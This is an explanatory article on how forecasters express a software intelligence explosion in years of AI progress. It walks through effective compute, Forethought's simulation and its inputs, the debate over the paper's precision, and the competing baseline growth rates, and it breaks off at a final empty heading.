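# Measuring a software intelligence explosion in years of AI progress

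## What does "three years of AI progress in one year" mean?

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing extra hardware. It depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. A year earlier, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that software improvements could plausibly drive faster and faster progress even if the stock of hardware stopped growing.

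Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines the explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human labour fixed. An acceleration could meet that definition and still advance AI only a little, if it started slowly or soon ran out of improvements to find. Forecasters often measure the size of the advance in years of progress. "Three years of AI progress in one year" means that AI would advance as far in twelve months as it would have in three years at the recent pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives a probability of about 60% to an explosion at least that dramatic.

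### Effective compute

Measuring AI progress in years relies on a quantity called effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to develop an AI system. Software, in this literature, covers every other source of progress: algorithms, training data, further training after a model's first large training run, and the programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in steps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives filtering training data as an example of a software innovation. A developer who filters well can reach the same level of capability with less training compute.

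That makes it possible to express software progress as if it were extra hardware. Effective compute is the compute a developer would need to match a model's performance using algorithms from a fixed reference date. Suppose a company trains a model this year with four times last year's compute, and its algorithms now need only a third as much compute for a given result. The new model performs like one trained with twelve times last year's compute and last year's algorithms, so effective compute has grown twelvefold.

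Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly growth in the same way in *From AGI to ASI*. They multiply improvements in hardware (1.5 times a year), growth in spending on hardware (2.5 times) and gains in algorithmic efficiency (3 times) to get 11.25, which they round down to ten. Their figure for algorithms draws on image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, which would amount to a nearly 60,000-fold reduction over a decade.

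Factors this large are awkward to write out, so forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so a 1,000-fold increase is three OOMs and a million-fold increase is six. A threefold increase is about half an OOM, because two threefold increases in a row make a ninefold increase, which is close to ten.

### From orders of magnitude to years

The conversion is a single division:

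**years of AI progress = OOMs of effective compute gained ÷ OOMs gained in a baseline year**

The number of years of progress is log₁₀(G) ÷ log₁₀(b), where G is the total growth factor and b is the growth factor of a baseline year. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a baseline year is worth one order of magnitude (OOM). A 1,000-fold gain is worth 3 ÷ 1 = 3 years, and a million-fold gain six. A faster baseline makes each year worth more, so the same gain comes to fewer years. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt puts recent growth at about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs, so he counts his median forecast of six OOMs as about five years. Both baselines fit the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which puts annual growth at about fivefold for training compute and two- to sixfold for algorithmic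 efficiency, or ten- to thirtyfold combined.

The measure uses a logarithm because effective compute grows by multiplication, while years are added together. If effective compute grows tenfold each year for three years, it goes from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000. The logarithm converts that thousandfold growth into three years of progress, one for each tenfold increase. The third year adds 900 units of effective compute and the first adds only 9, but they count equally.

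Counting each year of progress equally makes sense only if equal ratios of effective compute bring roughly equal steps in what AI can do. Forethought explicitly assumes that each further doubling will improve capabilities as much as doublings have in recent years. Because the count is logarithmic, it isn't very sensitive to errors in the estimated total gain. If a year of progress is a tenfold increase in effective compute, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the count by less than a third of a year. For the same reason, a small difference in years can represent an enormous difference in compute. Ten years at that rate is a ten-billion-fold increase, while seven years is a ten-million-fold increase.

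A baseline year of AI progress includes growth in both hardware and software. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays the same, so the whole gain has to come from software. "Three years of AI progress" therefore requires more than three years' worth of software progress. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so it equates three years of AI progress with six years of software progress.

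### Size and speed

A figure in years of AI progress can describe either the size of an explosion or its speed, and an explosion can easily be high on one measure and low on the other. Size is the total progress, in years, between the start of the explosion and the point where it fades. Speed is the number of years of progress per calendar year. The table shows a few worked cases at the tenfold baseline.

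| Growth in effective compute | Years of AI progress | Calendar time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 1 year | 3 times normal |
| 1,000-fold | 3 | 4 months | 9 times normal |
| 10 billion-fold | 10 | 1 year | 10 times normal |
| 10 billion-fold | 10 | 5 years | 2 times normal |

The explosion in the last row is very large, more than three times the size of the first, but anyone living through it would see AI progress at only twice the usual pace. Five ordinary years would have brought five years of progress anyway, and the explosion adds five more.

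A change can affect the speed of a software intelligence explosion much more than its size. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial jump in the pace of research makes the whole explosion run twice as fast but doesn't change how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson drew the same distinction in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, when readers asked why his simulation held compute constant although companies would surely keep buying chips. He replied that more compute might deliver ten years of progress in six months instead of twelve. But progress slows fairly quickly once improvements become hard enough to find, so the full twelve months might still bring only about eleven years of progress, a tenth more than without the extra compute.

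The pace of progress changes during an explosion, so it matters which period a forecaster has in mind. Davidson and Houlden consider whether a certain number of years of progress would fit into a period of fixed length, either a year or four months. Chan and colleagues instead calculate the pace at a single moment. They find that if the returns to research stay at their historical estimates and no other bottleneck appears, progress would be ten times faster than today about a year and a half after AI fully automates AI research. At that pace, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. This is a weaker result than "ten years in one year", because progress would have been slower for most of that year and a half.

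### What kind of year

"A year of progress" is ambiguous because AI companies hire more researchers and buy more computers each year, and the usual pace of progress depends on that growth. The phrase could mean the progress companies would make in a year if they kept growing, or if they kept today's staff and computers.

Greenblatt measures progress against growing companies. He forecasts five years of progress in the first year after full automation, compared with what would have happened with human labour only, including the trend of increasing labour and compute. The choice of baseline matters because discoveries tend to get harder. If each equal step in software requires doubling the total research effort spent so far, an industry that grows fast enough to double its accumulated effort every year takes three steps in three years. A team of constant size that needs one year for the first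 step needs two for the second and four for the third, or seven years in all. The same progress therefore counts as three years measured against the growing industry and seven measured against the constant team.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use a yardstick with constant inputs. They ask how many weeks of software research without AI assistance would equal one week with it, if neither side significantly expanded its compute. For longer periods, they imagine a fixed number of human researchers working on fixed hardware. Growth in inputs hardly matters over a single week, but it matters a great deal over decades. Their median estimates are roughly 4, 19 and 95 years of such work for three successive steps, which lead from AI that can do the job of the best human programmers to AI vastly better than people at every cognitive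 task. They expect AI-assisted research to cover the whole distance in about one calendar year. They say these estimates rest largely on intuition. Even if the estimates were exact, their total of more than a hundred years should not be read as years of AI progress in Greenblatt's sense, because it assumes no growth in inputs and covers only software.

Once AI tools have begun to speed up research, a calendar year contains more than one year of progress. Greenblatt imagines that during 2027 AI systems rise from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its few best researchers, while progress already runs at three times its old, unassisted rate. That rise took one calendar year but three years of progress, so five more years of progress would move AI forward by about 1.7 times the same distance. A forecaster who forgot the earlier acceleration would say five times, which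 counts the help from AI twice.

He notes that measuring against the average pace of a past period, including whatever help AI gave at the time, avoids the correction. Davidson and Houlden do this for 2020–2024, so their year of AI progress is the combined progress from hardware and software in an average year of that period. If AI contributed little to research in those years and the old trend would have continued, their year and Greenblatt's are nearly the same.

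### How forecasters came to count in years

The concept of effective compute predates the practice of converting it into years of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits the concept to Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated when developers could afford the compute to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra accounted for expected algorithmic progress by converting it into an equivalent increase in training compute.

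The step from there to "a decade in a year" appears in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He attributed recent progress to about half an OOM a year from compute and another half from algorithms, plus the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks. He then predicted that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an OOM a year, a decade is five OOMs. His years count software progress alone; against a baseline of tenfold progress a year, which includes hardware, the same gain would be only about five years. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calls the period a "human-decade", which hints at the comparison with unassisted human research that Greenblatt later spelled out.

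Aschenbrenner also described the same five OOMs as another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models whose abilities he compared to those of a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Much of the unit's appeal comes from such comparisons, because many people remember what a few years of AI progress brought, while hardly anyone can picture a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. Forethought points to the three years between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and to the three between ChatGPT and o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Three years of progress in one year would mean a jump of roughly that size within twelve months, starting from systems that already match top human experts in AI research.

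Measuring AI progress in years also lets readers compare it directly with the pace of institutions. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and a reader can weigh that delay against a forecast of three years' progress in one without knowing what an OOM is. Greenblatt thinks years are a reasonable aid to intuition but prefers to work in OOMs, because several methods for analysing effective compute do not carry over directly to years.

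Later definitions of a software intelligence explosion use this unit. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe it as multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year through software advances alone. Chan and colleagues (2026) require years of advances in "months or less".

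## How does the Forethought forecast arrive at its number of years?

Davidson and Houlden get their number of years from a simulation. It starts on the day an AI company fully automates its research and tracks how long each further doubling of AI software takes. They run it many times with different inputs and check whether each run contains a twelve-month period with at least three years' worth of progress, or at least ten. The share of runs that meet each threshold is the forecast's probability for that threshold.

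### Starting from full automation

Forethought starts its forecast from an AI it calls ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Full automation could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones, and these would speed up research by very different amounts. Davidson and Houlden therefore specify that ASARA replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold.

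The answer depends on where they draw this line. A weaker definition would start the count earlier, and the explosion would begin slowly, over a period when growing compute would in reality be speeding it up. If the definition were much stronger, much of the explosion would already be over when the count began.

The Forethought forecast holds the company's compute fixed from the starting day on, which lowers its estimate. It also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or assess legal risk, which raises the estimate.

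### The doubling-time rule

Research in the model needs labour (L) and compute for experiments (C). Forethought combines them as L^α × C^(1−α), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas form. At the middle value of α, 0.5, quadrupling labour while compute stays fixed doubles the research input. In this form, extra labour always helps, but by less and less, and a shortage of compute never halts research. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption.

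Two more exponents describe how research input turns into better software. λ accounts for people or AI systems getting in each other's way when many work at once, and β accounts for discoveries getting harder as software improves. The growth rate of software is proportional to the research input raised to the power λ, divided by the level of software raised to the power β.

Once AI does the research, better software means more research labour. Each doubling of software doubles L, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ), while harder discoveries divide it by 2^β. Davidson and Houlden write p for αλ and r for αλ ÷ β, and the whole simulation comes down to one rule:

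**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

If a company suddenly doubled the number of researchers working in parallel, the pace of software progress would be multiplied by 2^p, a gain of about 23% when p is 0.3. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent so far doubles.

If r is exactly 1, the extra labour offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, and every doubling takes as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, which would cut the doubling time by more than half after 24 doublings. Each doubling takes about 14% less time than the one before at r = 3.6, and about 37% more at r = 0.4.

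By itself, the rule would make software efficiency infinite in a finite time whenever r is above 1. To prevent this, Forethought adds effective limits, a ceiling on software efficiency. After each doubling, the simulation subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore stops accelerating well before the ceiling. In a run that starts at r = 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach it, and progress slows from then on.

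This straight-line decline is a guess. Returns might fall sharply long before progress nears the limits if further gains require huge experiments, or they might not fall much until the last factor of ten.

### The four inputs

Each run draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Input | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
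| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Distance to effective limits | 6 to 16 years of AI progress | 11 years |

The forecast draws the first three evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. It draws the distance to the limits evenly over its range.

The range for the initial speed-up comes mostly from asking researchers. Five of them estimated directly how much ASARA would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought doubles this to 10 times for software alone, because it attributes half of AI progress to software. When the same researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. Another estimate, of 21 times, came from interviews for *AI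 2027* about working with a tenth of the compute.

The model's own formula gives a speed-up of 15. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the thinking speed multiplies it by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed counts for more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8, below the formula's 15, partly because weaker AI systems will have made many of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

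Some measured evidence exists for r, but it needs a lot of adjusting. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, then makes five corrections.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Measured in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Add gains from work after the first training run | 4 |
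| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up before ASARA | 1.2 |

The final value of r is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. The correction for capability shows how much the result depends on them. Training that is twice as efficient lets a company build a smarter model, and Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many doublings of the number of copies would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they used 2. With 1.7, the same corrections would have given an r of about 1.0, which means no acceleration. With 2.5, they would have given about 1.5, which means considerable acceleration.

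An alternative calculation leaves out capability and counts only how efficiently a given AI can run. It puts r between 1 and 2, so acceleration doesn't depend entirely on the capability correction. Both calculations are based on limited data. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds suggestive evidence of r above 1 in several fields, but argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models.

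Davidson and Houlden knew of no good evidence on the gain from parallel labour. This gain affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, while r determines which of the two happens.

### From doublings to years

The simulation produces a list of doublings and the time each one took. To convert the doublings into years of AI progress, Forethought needs to know how many happen in an ordinary year, which depends on what is doubling.

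Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the first training run. But the simulation measures software in units of parallel labour, in which a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. They judged one doubling of training efficiency to be worth two doublings of parallel labour, so software measured this way doubles every three months.

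One last step leads from software to AI progress as a whole. Because Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, three years of AI progress take six years of software progress:

| Unit | One year of software progress | Three years of AI progress, from software alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software, in parallel labour | 4 doublings | 24 doublings |
| Training efficiency | 2 doublings | 12 doublings, or 3.6 OOMs |
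| Effective compute, at tenfold a year | 0.5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

The last two rows should match, because a gain in training efficiency is an equal gain in effective compute. They differ because Forethought uses two baseline rates. The main text estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The simulation assumes that training efficiency doubles twice a year and that hardware contributes as much again, so effective compute doubles four times a year, or grows sixteenfold. A footnote uses this faster rate. Three years of progress is a 1,000-fold gain at the main text's rate and a 4,096-fold gain at the simulation's.

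The gap is a fifth on a logarithmic scale, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Confusing training efficiency with parallel labour would cause a much larger error. Twenty-four doublings are a 17-million-fold increase, or 7.2 OOMs. A reader who mistook them for effective compute would count about seven years, while Forethought counts three.

The length of an ordinary doubling affects the result only when r is above or below 1. If r stays at 1, software progress that is six times faster than usual fits six years of ordinary progress into one year, whether a doubling usually takes three months or nine. At other values of r, the pace changes with each doubling, so shorter doublings produce more changes in the same time.

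The assumption that software accounts for half of AI progress also enters the forecast twice. It doubles the researchers' estimates of the initial speed-up, then halves the simulated software progress to convert it into AI progress. The two steps largely cancel for the part of the forecast that relies on the researchers' estimates.

### How the limits became 6 to 16 years

The distance to the effective limits began as an estimate in OOMs of training efficiency, with human learning as a halfway mark.

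Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in thirty years of learning. It assumes that training ASARA would take 10^28 calculations, and that ASARA would then do as much useful research per calculation as a human expert. ASARA's training would therefore be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of four OOMs. Because both numbers are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six OOMs for the gap.

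The forecast then estimates how far human learning falls short of the best possible. The largest shortfall it lists is that people see very little data for the size of their brains. A rule of thumb for language models, from a 2022 DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla, calls for about 20 pieces of text per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, which play a similar role, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10^9 data points in thirty years. If the rule held for brains, a better balance between size and data would save about 4.5 OOMs of training compute. It may not hold, so the estimated saving ranges from 10-fold to 100,000-fold.

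The other items are smaller and rest more on guesswork. People spend little of their time on focused study, and the material they study could be better. Brains have to fit biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Another item is a 3- to 30-fold gain from fundamental improvements to how the brain learns.

Multiplying all the low guesses gives 4 OOMs beyond human learning, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper end to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 OOMs.

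At tenfold growth a year, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress. They equal 12 to 32 years of software progress, at half an order of magnitude a year.

The simulation takes the ceiling as a number of doublings. At the faster baseline of four doublings a year, 6 to 16 years become 24 to 64 doublings. But 6 to 16 OOMs are only 20 to 53 doublings, so converting OOMs to years at one rate and years to doublings at another adds a fifth to the room for improvement.

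The 24 to 64 doublings to the ceiling must be doublings of effective compute. Ten years of AI progress takes 80 doublings of software measured in parallel labour, so if the ceiling were at most 64 of those away, no run could reach ten years, but some do. Elsewhere in the model, each doubling of effective compute counts as two doublings of parallel labour. With that conversion, the ceiling is 48 to 128 doublings of parallel labour away, which at 8 doublings a year is again 6 to 16 years of progress.

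Other Forethought work gives similar figures. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the room for software progress at about 12 OOMs, and *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts it at about 13. The figure of 12 is not independent support, because it uses the same estimate of four to ten OOMs beyond human learning. It is slightly higher than the midpoint of 11 because the calculation starts from a future model trained with ten times as much compute as ASARA.

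The historical record is a reason to doubt gains this large. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two OOMs in three years, and it had no examples of much bigger gains over any period. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Forethought's LessWrong post, pointed out that this finding measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach an old level of performance. The limits in the model concern how much better a system could become with the same compute, and there may be far more room for that kind of improvement. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument.

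### What the simulation finds

With every input at its middle value, the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or about eleven days. Doublings shorten to less than nine days by the time software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limits, then lengthen. This run produces three years of AI progress in a little over seven months, and slightly more than four years of progress in the first year. At its fastest, overall AI progress is between five and six times the ordinary pace.

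Across all runs, 57% contain a year with at least three years of AI progress and 18% contain a year with at least ten. These are the figures that Forethought rounds to 60% and 20%. Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants, alongside a fresh set of baseline runs whose results differ from the headline by a point:

| Version | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
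|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56% | 17% | 41% | 12% |
| With retraining time | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual boost | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

In the baseline, nearly three-quarters of the runs that fit three years of AI progress into one year also fit it into four months. Runs with favourable inputs tend to exceed three years of progress by a wide margin, so the forecast is a wide spread with three years near the middle.

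In the retraining variant, a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software. As progress speeds up, training has to get shorter, and some of the software gains go into shortening it. In a typical accelerating run, software therefore has to double six times before the pace of progress doubles, compared with about five times without retraining. The results barely change, and the chance of ten years of progress rises slightly, because retraining softens slowdowns as well as accelerations. Once progress slows, a company can let training take longer again.

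The gradual-boost variant starts earlier, with AI that speeds up research by only 10%, and the boost grows over five years to the full value drawn for that run. This variant gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year, and Davidson has since said on LessWrong that he considers it probably the best version. Most of the increase over the baseline comes from changes to the inputs. The baseline lowers r to allow for easy improvements made before ASARA. The variant simulates those years, so it doesn't need the discount, and the median r goes back up to 1.7. The limits also move out to between 9 and 19 years, because software starts from a less advanced point.

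With these ranges, r starts above 1 in about 74% of draws, up from 58%, and the limits are more than ten years away in 90%, up from 60%. Davidson says the gradual start would have slowed the explosion if the inputs had stayed the same. The choice between 18% and 32% therefore depends mostly on how large the earlier discount should have been.

Forethought warns readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. It puts more trust in a looser conclusion, that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times faster than usual and could possibly be more than ten times faster, but won't be thirty times faster without a radically new approach to AI. The simulation provides no evidence for the last claim, because its ceiling of at most 16 years of progress means no run could reach thirty.

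### Why three years is likely and ten is not

Finnveden tried to work out where the two headline probabilities came from in the comments on Forethought's post. His reconstruction lets readers check them without running the code.

The calculation starts with r fixed at 1, so software progress keeps its initial speed. Three years of AI progress then fit into one year only if the initial speed-up is above 6. In the simulation, a speed-up of 6 cuts the doubling time from three months to half a month, so the 24 doublings that count as three years of AI progress take exactly a year. About 60% of the draws for the speed-up are above 6.

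The speed-up needed for three years of progress in one year depends on r. With p at 0.3 and the ceiling ignored, it falls to about 4 if r is 1.2 and rises to about 12 if r is 0.8. Values of r much further from 1 almost determine the outcome, whatever the speed-up. The speed-up and r are each slightly more likely than not to be high enough to favour this outcome, so it is slightly more likely than not overall. The ceiling matters little because even the nearest one is six years of progress away. Finnveden found that the gradual decline of r towards the limits lowers the probability by only five to ten percentage points.

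Ten years is a different problem. At a constant pace it would take a speed-up of 20, which only about one draw in six exceeds, so most of the runs that get there have to accelerate. They also need enough room below the ceiling. Finnveden tested each condition in the online version of the model:

- With no ceiling, the chance of ten years in one was about 60%, roughly the chance that r starts above 1.
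- With r set to 3.6, it was again about 60%, the chance that the limits are more than ten years away.
- With r constant until software hits the ceiling, it was 33%, close to 0.6 × 0.6.

The drop from 33% to 18% comes from progress slowing down on the way to the ceiling. Finnveden suggested accounting for this with a safety margin. The limits may have to be at least 11 years away, because the last year of progress is slow, and r may have to start above 1.5, so that progress can speed up before r falls below 1. Half of the draws meet the first condition and about 40% meet the second, so about 20% would meet both if the conditions are independent.

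Davidson called this a great analysis and said that it checked out. He added that the figure might be lower, because a high r today is weak evidence that r will stay above 1 until software is close to its limits. In the model, a run that starts at r = 4 keeps accelerating for three-quarters of the way to the ceiling, however far away that is. If returns fall faster than this, most of the runs that reach ten years would lose momentum before getting there.

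### The dispute over false precision

The ten-year figure depends heavily on the distance to the limits, the least well-founded of the four inputs. Another commenter on Forethought's post asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning should be worth 3- to 30-fold and not 300-fold or three million-fold. Known physical limits barely constrain the number. The same is true of the 3- to 300-fold range for data quality, and the commenter could find no argument in the paper ruling out larger values.

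Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles. The commenter agreed that the code was simple but repeated the complaint that a 40-page paper with growth equations and random sampling looks far more rigorous than its evidence justifies. The commenter argued that busy readers who see only the headline will assume that solid evidence constrains it.

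Davidson conceded a good deal about the limits. He called the entry for fundamental improvements, which covered everything the rest of the list had missed, especially ungrounded. For this part of the paper, he had asked various people which gains over the brain were possible and how large they might be, then had others review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's opening description of what it evaluated, and added warnings about guesswork.

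He thought the paper did contain some evidence about size. It gives reasons to think that r may already be below 1 when ASARA arrives, in which case the explosion would be short. Ten OOMs would also be a very large gain for most technologies, so returns could well fall off before software improved that much. The estimated gap between ASARA and human learning is evidence too, because it could have turned out much larger or smaller. He thought even the bare guesses gave some information, since the people he asked might have found no important way to improve on the brain.

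The objection is right about the upper end of the range. A few items on the list are large and fairly concrete, so the list can support a claim that several OOMs of improvement remain. But it can't establish that the total stops at 16. Davidson and Houlden set that figure by judgement when they cut 14 OOMs to ten.

The assumed upper limit affects some of the forecast's probabilities more than others. Finnveden thought the high end was not so extreme for arbitrarily advanced technology, and in response Davidson reran the model with up to 16 OOMs of room beyond human learning instead of ten. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

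## Which past years set the rate, and how fast were they?

Forethought measures a software intelligence explosion against progress from 2020 to 2024, when effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Other forecasters use different years, or count more kinds of improvement over the same years, and get rates as high as 35-fold a year. A million-fold gain, or six orders of magnitude (OOMs), equals six years of progress at Forethought's rate and less than four at the highest rate.

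### Four baseline rates

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) multiplies two yearly rates to get growth of more than tenfold a year: about 4.5-fold for the training compute of leading models since 2010, and threefold for the efficiency of training algorithms. This combined figure covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

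Developers also improve a model after pre-training, through further training and by giving it tools. Anthropic has informally estimated that these post-training improvements provide another threefold gain a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this gain, which raises their rate to more than 30-fold a year. A year of AI progress can therefore mean 1 order of magnitude without post-training improvements, or 1.5 with them.

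Greenblatt's figure of about 15-fold a year includes post-training, but he expected growth in compute to slow. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), he multiplies 3.5-fold annual growth in training compute by a 4.5-fold gain from software, which gives about 16. Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth at the time was 4.5-fold a year. With that estimate, his baseline would have been 20-fold, and his six orders of magnitude would have equaled 4.6 years of progress instead of about five.

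In May 2025, Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, used growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for compute and 6.3-fold a year for software. The software figure allows for post-training and for new algorithms that help more as models get larger. Together the two rates imply about 28-fold growth a year. Anthropic estimates a higher rate, about 35-fold a year for 2018 to 2024, and uses it to define a safety threshold.

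| Baseline | Period | Growth a year | OOMs a year | Six OOMs in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 2020–2024 | 10× | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Greenblatt | Recent years, as of 2025 | 15× | 1.18 | 5.1 |
| Lifland | Recent years, as of 2025 | 28× | 1.45 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | 2018–2024 | 35× | 1.54 | 3.9 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a rate of 25-fold a year, but it measures growth in the number of AI systems that companies could run at a fixed level of ability, so it isn't another baseline. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. They point out that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The compute available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, and multiplying the two factors gives 25.

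That is growth in the total amount of work AI systems can do. A company could double it by running its existing models on twice as many chips, without making its best model any more capable. Dividing six OOMs of effective compute by this rate would give 4.3 "years", but the number would have no clear meaning.

### Why a faster baseline gives fewer years

Every row of the table describes the same explosion. With a faster baseline, each year represents more progress, so the explosion amounts to fewer years. Anthropic's yearly growth factor is 3.5 times Forethought's, but the two counts of years differ only by a factor of about 1.5 because the count depends on the logarithm of the growth factor.

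Dividing a gain by a new baseline makes sense only if the gain doesn't depend on the old one. Forethought's estimate of how much software can still improve meets this condition. It puts the limits 6 to 16 OOMs away, mostly by comparing AI with the human brain, and that comparison doesn't depend on how fast AI has been improving. At 35-fold a year, 6 to 16 OOMs are 3.9 to 10.4 years of progress. Ten years of progress in one year would then be almost impossible, even if the limits were at the far end of Forethought's range.

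When a forecast starts from a speed-up instead, the choice of baseline changes the number of OOMs but not the number of years. Suppose a forecaster thinks automated researchers will make AI progress five times as fast as it has recently been. A year at that pace brings five years of progress on any baseline, but that is 5 OOMs if recent progress was tenfold a year and 7.7 if it was 35-fold. Greenblatt's six OOMs are partly this kind of forecast. Redwood Research says the natural ways to estimate the first year's progress start from how much faster research becomes than it was when people did it. A reader who accepts Greenblatt's reasoning but thinks recent growth was 28-fold a year might therefore want to raise the six OOMs and keep the five years.

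The gain and the baseline also have to cover the same kinds of progress. At 30-fold a year with post-training included, three ordinary years bring 4.4 OOMs. Dividing that gain by a baseline of tenfold a year, which covers pre-training alone, would give 4.4 years of progress instead of three.

### How Epoch AI measures training compute

Forecasters disagree most about software, which is harder to measure than training compute. For training compute, nearly all of them start from Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

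Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. When a developer publishes how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it trained on, Epoch AI estimates the total by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations.

Researchers can also estimate training compute from records of hardware use. OpenAI disclosed that training gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed and multiplied that rate by the hours. This gave 4.5 × 10^24 calculations, to which Epoch AI added a tenth for post-training.

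Companies publish neither kind of information about most of their best models, so Epoch AI has to estimate from partial evidence. It estimated the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Its 90% interval for GPT-4's training compute runs from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For several other models, it inferred compute from test scores. Those inferred values can't be used to measure how much compute improves test scores, because Epoch AI had to assume a relationship between the two to produce them.

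Errors in the compute estimates for individual models don't affect the trend much, because training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the estimate at one end of that range were wrong by a factor of three, the growth rate would still be between about 4x and 6x per year.

The measured rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* used language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out, which left 42 models from 2020 onwards. Its trend therefore describes the largest training runs, which don't always produce the most capable models.

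### How the choice of years changes the rate

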